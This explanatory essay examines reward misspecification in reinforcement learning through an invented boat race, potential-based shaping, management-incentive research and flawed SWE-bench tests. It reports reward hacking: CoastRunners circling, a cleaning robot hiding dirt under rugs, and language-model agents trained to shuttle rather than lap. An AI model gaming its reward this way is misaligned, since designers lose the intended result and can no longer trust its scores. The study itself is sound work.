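Call the rewards for passing buoy A on the left and right A_L and A_R, and use B_L and B_R for buoy B. Both acceptable policies should earn the highest possible total per loop, M:

A_L + B_R = M and A_R + B_L = M

Adding the two equations and regrouping the terms gives

(A_L + B_L) + (A_R + B_R) = 2M

The brackets hold the totals for passing both buoys on the left and both on the right. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Therefore, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

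This task violates what Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, because the better side at buoy B depends on which side the boat chose at buoy A. Memory solves the problem, as it did for counting laps. If the boat can observe which side it chose last, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the opposite side at the next buoy.

Abel and colleagues also looked for such failures in small, randomly generated environments, most with four situations and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, and in nearly every setting some of those sets had no matching reward, so the failures aren't limited to hand-picked cases. But few designers would want a random set of policies, so we can't tell from this result how often practical goals have the same problem.

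Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, for a fully known environment with a finite number of situations. A boat designer would struggle to use it, because it needs a complete model of the race and a statement of which policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists for several ways of ranking policies, where Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples.

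### The case for one number, and the case against

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It learned to balance attack against defence and to play safe when ahead, without a separate reward for either. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods built for several objectives may suit particular applications but usually don't generalise.

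AlphaZero shows that one number can be enough when winning is all that matters. Its designers didn't have to weigh a win in Go against harms such as collisions. *Reward is enough* makes a broader argument, but it addresses a different question, which is whether pursuing a reward can lead an agent to develop many abilities. Silver and colleagues separate this question from the reward hypothesis. They suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion. Such an agent could become very capable and still be useless to a designer who wanted something else.

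In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. They point out that a single number cannot represent strict priorities among objectives. They also note that a method that handles several rewards can handle one, whereas adding several rewards together loses information. Bowling and colleagues accept that separate rewards can express more goals, but say that the additional goals violate at least one of their five conditions. This counts against separate rewards only if a reasonable goal has to meet all five.

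The more practical advantage is that a designer can postpone choosing the weights. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on a fixed mix of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and train the car again. A car that had already learned several policies for different weights could switch to another one straight away.

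For the boat, the designer could train a set of policies and then choose between, for example, one that wins 30 percent of races with 0.5 collisions and one that wins 60 percent with 4 collisions. The designer would then not have to guess how much a collision should count against a win before seeing these figures, but training would take longer. The designer would still have to pick a policy before the boat could race, and Knox and colleagues note that many of their checks also apply to that choice.

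## Why not reward only the finish?

A designer who gives a reward of 1 for finishing the race, and nothing for anything else, has no weights to choose. Shuttling over the line and staying in dock both earn nothing. A reward like this, which comes rarely, is called a *sparse reward*. A *dense reward* comes at most steps, for example for each metre of progress. The sparse reward is closer to what the designer wants, but an untrained boat may never receive it.

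Suppose an untrained boat reaches each next gate with probability one half, and otherwise crashes or runs out of time. To finish, it has to succeed at twelve gates in a row:

(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

A boat with a one-half chance of passing each of 12 gates finishes about once in 4,096 runs. A fast simulator can manage that many, although there is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 4,096 runs reaches the finish. If the chance is one tenth per gate, the boat finishes about once in a trillion runs, and a simulator that completed a thousand runs every second would need about 32 years for each finish.

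Until the first finish, every run has a total reward of 0, so training can't favor better runs over worse ones. A boat that reached gate 11 gets the same 0 as a boat that drove straight into a wall. Even after a lucky finish, the reward doesn't identify which of the agent's 120 actions helped.

AlphaZero also received its reward only at the end of a game. But a game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, so AlphaZero got a +1 or a −1 from its first games. An untrained boat gets no such signal from a reward for finishing.

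The problem shrinks quickly as the boat improves. If it passes each gate nine times in ten, it finishes 28 percent of its runs, and the sparse reward becomes quite informative. A designer can make finishes more frequent early in training by starting the boat just before the last gate, where it finishes half the time even in the first example, and moving the start back as it learns. This keeps the reward faithful to the goal, but it requires a simulator that can place a boat anywhere on the course.

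### How discounting shrinks a distant reward

Most training methods also apply a discount factor γ, so the agent seeks a high value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

instead of the plain sum. One reason is practical. In their gridworld experiments, Leike and colleagues didn't count discounting as part of the task, but their agents used a factor of 0.99 per step to stop their estimates of future reward from growing without limit.

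With one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a finish after 120 seconds is worth 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, at the start of the race. A finish after 150 seconds is worth only 0.22, so discounting has the useful side effect of giving the boat a reason to hurry, which the reward alone doesn't.

If the boat steers ten times a second instead, the same race takes 1,200 steps. At the start, the finish is now worth

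0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 millionths. Even a reward of 100,000 for finishing would be worth less than 0.6 at the start, so one point within the next few steps would count for more. The agent also has to estimate these values from experience, and an error far too small to matter elsewhere would hide the finish completely.

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 brings the value back to 0.30. But it also gives substantial weight to rewards over roughly the next 1,000 steps, up from 100. The agent's estimates then include many more chance events, which usually makes them noisier and slows learning.

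### Loops that earn points

The common answer is to add rewards along the way. Suppose the boat gets one point each time it crosses a gate in the forward direction. It now learns from the first gate it crosses, and a boat that finishes the race earns 12 points. But a boat that keeps turning back to cross the same gate again, scoring once every 4 seconds, matches that total in 48 seconds and earns 75 points in 300 seconds.

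This is a *positive reward loop*, a sequence of moves that earns the agent a net reward and returns it to where it began. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into one in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

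As an invented example, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then back again, so each circle earns about 60 points. After 17 circles, the bicycle has earned more than it would by riding to the goal, and it is back at the start.

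In the boat race, game points create a larger loop. Hitting every target on the course earns 150 points, but circling in the lagoon, as the boat in OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment did, earns 600. A designer might therefore add a bonus B for finishing. Finishing beats circling if

150 + B > 600

so the bonus has to exceed 450. But this figure depends on the time limit. If the designer doubles the limit to 600 seconds, circling earns 1,200 points and the bonus has to exceed 1,050. Without a time limit, no bonus is large enough.

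Even a bonus of 450 points is enough only if the boat must choose between racing and circling. If we ignore the time spent travelling to and from the circling spot, the boat can circle for 180 seconds, earn 360 points, and then race for the remaining 120 seconds. Its total is 510 + B, which is more than the 150 + B it would earn by only racing, whatever the size of the bonus B. The bonus gets the boat to finish, but in last place and just before time runs out.

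A bonus for winning would remove this option, since a boat that sets off three minutes late won't win. But the bonus, W, would have to be larger because the boat won't always win. A boat that wins 30 percent of its races and hits every target on the course averages 150 + 0.3W, so W has to exceed 1,500 for racing to score more than staying in the lagoon. Weaker boats, which include every boat early in training, would need an even larger bonus.

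Discounting changes these figures again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second and points spread evenly over time, a finish bonus above about 380 makes racing immediately the best policy, because every circuit of the lagoon delays the bonus. If the boat steers ten times a second and the factor is still 0.99 per step, the bonus has to exceed about 1.3 million. Making the boat steer more often could therefore make circling the lagoon the best policy again, even with the reward function unchanged.

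### Shaping that cancels around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, traced some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the extra reward. They also showed which form is safe. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every situation, with higher numbers for situations that look closer to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

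F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the agent gets the change in potential. It gains when it moves to a more promising situation and loses the same amount when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, take a run through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the extra rewards:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does every other term except the first and the last, leaving

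Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, each step's extra reward is multiplied by one more factor of γ than the step before. The γ inside the formula makes neighbouring terms match again, so they still cancel, and the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The designer now sets the potential to zero once a run is over, however it ends. The total becomes −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the boat started. Every policy from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the policies rank the same as they did under the original reward.

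A closed loop also earns nothing under the first sum, because the boat returns to the situation it started from and the first and last potentials cancel. Klassen gives the example of a loop through four situations with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The first three steps earn 3 each, and the step back to the start loses 9. With discounting, one loop can leave a small gain or loss, but the rest of the run cancels it.

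For the gate reward, the potential can be the number of forward crossings minus the number of backward crossings. The boat has to observe this count, just as it had to observe the state of the reward machine. Without discounting, a forward crossing adds 1 and a backward crossing subtracts 1, so going back and forth through a gate earns no net reward. Repeated overtaking also earned no net reward when the boat lost 10 for each place it gave up, and designers used the same symmetry to reward passing in the racing game Gran Turismo.

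If a designer discounts at 0.99 per second but forgets the γ in the formula, a boat can still earn a small reward for going back and forth. Crossing forwards gains 1 and crossing back two seconds later loses 0.98 after discounting, so the boat keeps about 0.02, which wouldn't beat finishing in this race.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run is also easy to forget, partly because it looks wrong. A boat that follows the course gets +1 at each of its first eleven gates. At the twelfth, the run ends and the potential falls from 11 to 0, so the boat gets −11. It would lose the same 11 if it crashed there or waited for time to run out, so these endings differ only in the reward of 1 for finishing.

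Suppose the designer leaves out the last step, so that the boat keeps a point for every gate. A reckless boat finishes 60 percent of its runs and crashes before the first gate in the rest. A timid boat always gets to gate 11 and never finishes. On the finish reward alone they average 0.6 and 0. With the leftover gate points they average

0.6 × (1 + 12) = 7.8

and 11, so the boat that never finishes now comes out ahead.

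*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a kind of converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, adding a potential difference is the only change that preserves the best policy in every environment. A designer who adds any other reward needs to know more about the environment to be sure the best policy stays the same. For example, a point per forward crossing would be harmless on a river too narrow to turn round in. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later worked out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies for a given task.

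### What shaping can't repair

The guarantee preserves the original ranking even when that ranking is wrong. If the boat's base reward is the in-game score, circling in the lagoon earns 600 and racing earns 150. A gate potential adds the same constant to both, so circling still earns 450 more. The gate rewards might steer an untrained boat towards the course for a while, but better training would eventually lead it back to circling.

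Osei ran into this problem with a cleaning robot. Only four of the grid's 25 cells contained dirt, and Osei found that random exploration gave too little signal for the robot to learn either to clean or to cheat in a practical amount of training. Osei therefore added a potential based on the robot's distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when it was carrying dirt. The robot trained with this potential covered dirt with rugs and delivered none of it to the bin.

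The shaping couldn't have made honest cleaning the better policy, because the sensor reward didn't favour it. Before training, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, averaging 24.0 on the sensor and delivering none of the four pieces. The other carried dirt to the bin, averaging 23.9 and delivering 3.6 pieces. Adding the same constant to both sensor scores leaves the cheating policy 0.1 ahead.

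The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Shaping helps only if the potential is informative. Without discounting, a constant potential adds zero at every step, so the boat gets only the sparse reward. A potential can also be misleading. Suppose the designer uses the straight-line distance to the next gate, and a strip of land lies in between. The boat loses reward at every step it moves away from the gate to get round the land. Going round is still the best policy, but an untrained boat will probably spend a long time pushing against the shore.

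At the other extreme is a potential that makes learning almost trivial. Let V(s) be the highest discounted total the boat can still expect from situation s, and use V as the potential. The shaped reward for one step is then

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For the best action, r + γV(s′) equals V(s) on average, because the best total from s is the reward for one step plus the discounted best total from s′. If Φ = V, the shaped reward therefore averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one. The boat could then learn what to do from single steps, without ever reaching the finish. But a designer who knew V would already know how to race, so in practice Φ is a guess at V.

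Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The potential-based version sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted the extra rewards, which made it easier to tune. It helps that the extra rewards still cancel when the designer multiplies the potential by ten.

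### A boat race on eight cells

Leike and colleagues' grid version of CoastRunners is small enough to test these ideas exactly. The boat starts in the top left corner of a ring where arrow cells alternate with plain ones. Each move subtracts 1 point, entering an arrow cell clockwise adds 3, and a run lasts 100 moves.

Circling and shuttling earn exactly the same visible reward:

| Over 100 moves | Rewards in order | Visible total | Hidden score |
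|---|---|---|---|
| Circling clockwise | +2, −1, +2, −1, … | 50 | 100 |
| Shuttling over one arrow | +2, −1, +2, −1, … | 50 | 0 |

The rewards match at every move, so the tie holds for any discount factor. No other behaviour earns more, because a boat has to leave an arrow cell before it can enter one again. Leike and colleagues note in their released code that going clockwise is the correct solution but that "other solutions get the same reward". The tie makes the grid a milder case than CoastRunners, where circling in the lagoon earned more than racing.

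Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms on it, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned a high visible reward but a poor hidden score because they moved back and forth instead of completing laps. They ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was unstable, so the results describe agents that had learned reasonably well.

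If the two strategies earn the same reward, both algorithms probably settled on shuttling because it is easier to discover. A boat that picks among four directions at random has a 1/16 chance of making one forward-and-back trip from the start, and a 1/65,536 chance of completing a lap in eight moves. Once it has learned to shuttle, switching to laps would not increase its reward.

Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the fault is that the arrow reward isn't potential-based. They are right, since shuttling is a closed loop that earns a net reward. But a potential that depends only on the boat's cell wouldn't fix the race, because a lap also returns the boat to the same cell and so would earn nothing from the shaping. The designer needs either a separate reward for laps or a potential that counts them. On this grid, it is simpler to use the hidden score as the reward, with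 +1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each anticlockwise one. A lap then earns 8 and a forward-and-back trip earns 0. Leike and colleagues withheld this reward to imitate tasks where nobody can write it down.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the race with language models, which received the grid as text and chose one move at a time. Runs lasted 50 moves, so perfect circling would earn a visible 25 and a hidden 50. The models' instructions listed the possible moves but didn't mention laps or rewards. Without training on the race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and averaged 24.07 visible and 48.42 hidden. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 and 12.66, and in one recorded run it fell into a two-cell loop after move 36, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

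GPT-5-mini's loop is weak evidence that it was pursuing reward, since it earned less than half the visible reward of the model that did laps. Some failures may have occurred because the models didn't understand the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

The training results are clearer. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models directly on the visible reward, and all four ended up shuttling. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 out of 25, but their hidden scores ended near 0. None of the four showed such a gap before training.

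Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because the models found the shuttle at once and never tried a full lap. But the lap, which they describe as the globally optimal policy, is optimal only on the hidden score. Their training method compares the total rewards of several runs and favours the higher ones, and a run of perfect lapping would have the same total as a run of perfect shuttling, 25. More exploration would have led the models to try a lap, but training would not have favoured it over the shuttle.

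## Why do designers use a score that already exists?

A reward that matches the true goal of the invented boat race needs a way to count laps, a way to distinguish ramming from being rammed, and a penalty or limit for collisions. The designer doesn't have to build any of these to use the in-game score. The game already computes it, so the designer only has to pass the number to the agent.

The score is also a dense reward, meaning a frequent one. The course has fifteen targets, so a boat that finishes the race and hits them all is rewarded about every 8 seconds. An untrained boat that passes each gate with probability one half gets through about one gate per run. If the targets are spaced evenly along the three laps, getting that far earns about 12 points, so the boat can start learning before it happens to finish a race.

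Using an existing score saves more time as the number of games grows. OpenAI's Universe started with 100 Flash games that had a reward function. If a researcher needed a week to write and check a reward for each one, the job would take about two years. Universe's digit reader works with any game that shows a score.

### One score for every laboratory

Researchers relied on ready-made scores before Universe. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), by Marc Bellemare and three colleagues, presents software that lets an agent play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each game is different and was meant to challenge human players. Bellemare and his colleagues wanted to test general competence, meaning whether the same program could learn many games without special preparation for any of them. Writing a reward by hand for each game would have reintroduced some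 of that preparation.

*GDI* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, lists reasons for choosing Atari games. The games vary enough to support a claim of generality, and each is interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice. An independent party also made each game, which keeps out the experimenter's bias.

An independently written score is useful because a researcher who writes both the learning algorithm and the reward can unintentionally make them suit each other. Atari's programmers finished their games decades before anyone trained such algorithms on them, so they couldn't have favoured one. But for the same reason, they never had to consider whether their points would guide an agent that knew nothing about the game.

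Once many laboratories report the same score, a newcomer has a strong reason to use it too. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the Arcade Learning Environment a crucial choice because the paper's results must be comparable with existing research. A researcher who wrote a better reward for one of the games would have no existing results to compare theirs with.

A shared score doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a review of how researchers were using the software, found several evaluation methods in use and recommended some common practices. In the invented race, doubling the time limit doubles the score of a boat that circles in the lagoon, so two teams with different time limits could train the same policy and report very different scores.

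In many Atari games, the players' goal is a high score. Space Invaders keeps sending new waves of aliens until the player runs out of lives, so a good player is one who scores a lot. A designer who rewards the score in such a game is hardly using a proxy. The same *Revisiting* review credits Deep Q-Networks, a learning method from 2015, with being the first to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the Atari games. Results like this may have made the score look like a safe reward for games in general, including those with a finish line.

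### What the points were for

Game makers add points to entertain players and draw them towards interesting parts of the game. They can leave out anything players already know, as the makers of CoastRunners did. The maker of the invented race might have put three returning targets in the lagoon to reward players for exploring. A person would probably hit them a few times, then leave out of boredom or because the other boats were getting away. Boredom doesn't affect the score, so an agent trained on the score has no reason to leave.

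NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, separates the score from the goal more sharply. To win, a player must bring an amulet up from the depths of the dungeon and offer it to a god, which takes many hours even when it goes well. Along the way, the score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level.

An agent trained on this score has little reason to look for the amulet. It can stay on the upper levels and keep killing weak monsters, earning points for as long as it survives. Going deeper also earns points, but it exposes the agent to monsters that are likely to end the run. A cautious agent could keep getting better at scoring this way without getting closer to finishing the game. Human players don't need the score to direct them to the amulet, because they read about the quest at the start of the game.

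Outside games, the ready-made number is often something a company already records. Gilbert and colleagues describe a video app that rewards its recommendation system for the time people spend watching. YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of watch time a day, and more than 70 percent of views came from recommended videos. A company has good reason to record watch time, since it affects how much advertising the company can sell. But Gilbert and colleagues note that people who use sites like Twitter presumably want to share and read things that matter to them, rather than spend as long as possible there. They add that social media sites have mostly used other kinds of machine learning, so these examples are more about the choice of measure than about reinforcement learning.

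### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* reports that Amodei wanted the boat in CoastRunners to learn to win the race, but used points because winning was complicated to express rigorously and points seemed a sensible proxy. Christian regards this as a very old mistake and describes it with a phrase from management research, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

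The phrase comes from *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, who later updated it with newer examples (Kerr, 1995). He argues that people find out which activities bring rewards and do those, often neglecting everything else. An organisation can therefore get the opposite of what it wants while its reward system works as designed.

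One of his cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers usually kept quiet. Doctors' statements often didn't make clear which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask would have delayed payment, and the company also measured how quickly claims were paid. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

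The company's pay rises made matters worse. An outstanding employee got 5 percent, a normal one 4 percent, and a grossly negligent one 3 percent. Working hard and avoiding serious errors were therefore each worth at most one extra percentage point. But an employee who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole 4 or 5 percent. The company got good attendance, which was worth four or five times as much to an employee as accuracy.

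Even the attendance rule had a loophole. The company counted absences rather than days, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. An employee on a second absence and at risk of a third could extend the second until the first was more than six months old. Under the company's count, this gave the employee a better record than coming back and being late once.

Kerr's other cases include universities, where society hopes for good teaching but rewards professors almost entirely for research. Publications are easier to document than good teaching, and they do more for a professor's reputation at other universities. Kerr concludes that a professor who neglects students in favour of research is acting rationally.

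He suggests four causes for such systems:

- Managers are attracted to simple standards that they can count. These can work when a job is highly predictable, but elsewhere people tend to pursue the standard instead of the goal.
- Some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. A basketball player's points are more visible than the passes that set up a teammate.
- Some managers are hypocritical, and are getting the behaviour they really want.
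- Some reward systems put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Sending soldiers home after a fixed tour spreads the danger of war more evenly, but gives each soldier less reason to win it.

The in-game score is easy to count and easy to see. The CoastRunners researchers wanted a boat that raced, so hypocrisy doesn't explain their use of the score. Fairness may be part of the reason benchmarks in general use it, because using the score in every game treats all the algorithms alike, even in a game where a special reward would fit the goal better.

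Kerr's article collects examples but doesn't establish how common these mistakes are. He recalls that reviewers disliked its tone and that he added some data as a compromise to get it published. He also accepts that some people will do good work without being rewarded for it, in which case the employer is only "a fortunate bystander".

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the systems that Kerr criticised. They argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. A police department, for example, may need its officers to do some social work. This defence seems to depend on employees understanding the second goal and caring about it at least a little, whereas an agent that starts from a random policy and learns only from its reward has no second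 goal.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have worked out more precisely when rewarding a measurable part of a job does harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

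An example with a person in charge of the boat, instead of a program, illustrates the model. The owner hires a skipper, who divides the working week between practice and boat maintenance. The owner can tell from lap times how much the skipper has practised, but can't measure maintenance. The skipper takes some pride in the boat and does some of both without a bonus.

Suppose an hour of practice is worth $20 to the owner and an hour of maintenance is worth v. A bonus for practice makes the skipper practise more, but the extra hours are tiring, so each one takes half an hour away from maintenance. An extra hour of practice is then worth only

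20 − ½v

to the owner. The skipper will go on adding practice until another hour is no longer worth the effort at the bonus on offer. The best bonus is therefore this same amount, because it makes the skipper stop exactly where more practice would cost more than it brings in.

| Value of an hour of maintenance | Best bonus for an hour of practice |
|---|---|
| $0 | $20 |
| $20 | $10 |
| $40 | $0 |
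| $60 | −$10 |

If maintenance is worth nothing, the owner should pay a bonus equal to the full value of the practice. If maintenance is worth $40 an hour, the owner shouldn't pay any bonus, even though practice is valuable and lap times measure it perfectly. A $20 bonus would then add $20 worth of practice but lose $20 worth of maintenance, and it would tire the skipper out. In the last row, the recommended bonus is negative, which means a fine for practising. But a skipper can easily avoid a fine by sailing slowly on purpose, so the owner's best option may be to pay no bonus.

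Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula also allows for chance. If lap times depend partly on the wind, a bonus makes the skipper's income uncertain. A skipper who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept that uncertainty, which makes bonuses more expensive and reduces the best bonus further.

They prove a stronger result for a worker who doesn't mind how working hours are divided between tasks. Suppose the skipper is happy to work eight hours a day. On a fixed wage, the skipper will spend five hours practising and three on maintenance if the owner asks. But if the owner adds a bonus of even $1 for each hour of practice, the skipper earns more by practising all day. If a neglected boat can't race, the extra practice is worthless, and a fixed wage with no bonus is the best simple contract, even for a skipper who doesn't mind risk.

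Contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. This may be because a builder who hurried to earn the bonus might take less care over details that the contract doesn't mention. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and check its quality.

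Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee, who owns the business, kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The model predicts this, because a manager on a large bonus could neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. But they use these patterns to support the model and don't test it against every other explanation.

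The designer of a boat-racing agent can't use the equivalent of a fixed wage. A fixed wage works for people because they do some useful work anyway and can follow instructions about how to divide their effort between tasks. An agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

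The loss in the table does carry over. When a designer raises the reward for a part of the task that is easy to measure, the agent may give up something else to get it. Rewarding targets looks right to a designer who considers only whether hitting them helps a boat along the course, just as paying $20 for practice looks right to an owner who considers practice on its own.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that when performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict the activities that compete with the desired one instead of paying a bonus. A designer could do something similar by ending the run whenever the boat enters the lagoon. The boat could then score at most 150, and it would have to follow the course to hit all fifteen targets. The score still wouldn't reward going faster or crossing the finish line after the last target.

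### When experts write their own rewards

The usual alternative to a ready-made score is a reward adjusted by hand, which has its own problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Booth and colleagues tested what can go wrong with this in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

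A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and threw out combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents under different conditions and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed. In one comparison, they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 or 0.5.

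The rankings under one set of conditions were only weakly related to those under another. Some rewards did well with one discount factor and badly with another, and changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* a reward to an algorithm or its settings, by analogy with a model that fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones.

They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. Of these experts, 68 percent overfitted the reward to their algorithm and settings. More seriously, 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted, so a better learning algorithm would have brought their agents closer to the wrong behaviour.

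Booth and colleagues had told these experts how success would be measured, so the experts didn't have to work out the goal themselves. They could have used that measure as the reward, giving the agent 1 point for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Algorithms can often learn from this reward, though more slowly than from one that also encourages drinking. Many of the experts replaced this correct reward with an incorrect one of their own. When a ready-made score really is the objective, a designer has a good reason to use it unchanged.

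According to Booth and colleagues, some of the errors arose because the experts tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the grades over time. In the boat race, a designer might give 1 point for each second in the lead, half a point for each second elsewhere on the course and no points off the course. Each comparison between two situations seems right. But a boat that leads all the way and finishes in 120 seconds gets 120 points, while one that stays at the back for 300 seconds gets 150.

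Hungry Thirsty is very small, and the experts had limited freedom in how to write its reward, so these percentages may not apply to larger projects. But a designer of a larger system has more parts to combine and is less able to check what the best policy would be.

Overfitted rewards also make research results harder to trust. If a researcher tunes the boat's reward with a new algorithm and then tries an older algorithm on the same reward, the older one may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. A game's own score avoids this bias and is easier for other researchers to reproduce. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

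*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to catch a bad reward function before anyone relies on it, by measuring how well it agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs. A designer could use this measure to find that a reward function scores the dawdling boat above the winner. According to the paper, the result can be misleading if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

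### Test suites as scores

Software tests are a ready-made score for code. When programmers add a feature or fix a bug, they usually also write tests, which are short programs that check whether the new code behaves as it should. Developers of language models can use these tests to reward a model during training or to measure how well a finished model writes code. The tests give a clear result without a human judge and apply the same standard to every model.

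SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from real projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A model gets the code as it was before a change and a description of the problem, and has to make the change itself. The benchmark then runs the project's tests. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems meant to exclude faulty ones. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

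That article reported an audit in which OpenAI looked for flaws in the tests. According to a news report by Moen (2026), OpenAI chose the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample wasn't random. At least 82 of these (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

A guide by theorydelta breaks this figure down. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too strict, for instance because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description left out. The original programmers had chosen the name and just built the extra features, so they could take this knowledge for granted when writing tests, much as the designers of a racing game's score can take for granted that players know what a race is.

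The guide wrongly applies the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a model would usually pass those problems.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which makes the strict tests more misleading. A model that remembers the original solution can supply the unmentioned function name, while a model that solves the problem from scratch and chooses another name fails. If a developer used the same tests as a training reward, a correct solution with the wrong name would earn nothing, so the model would learn to guess names even if it never tried to cheat.

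OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, again partly because of overly strict tests, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

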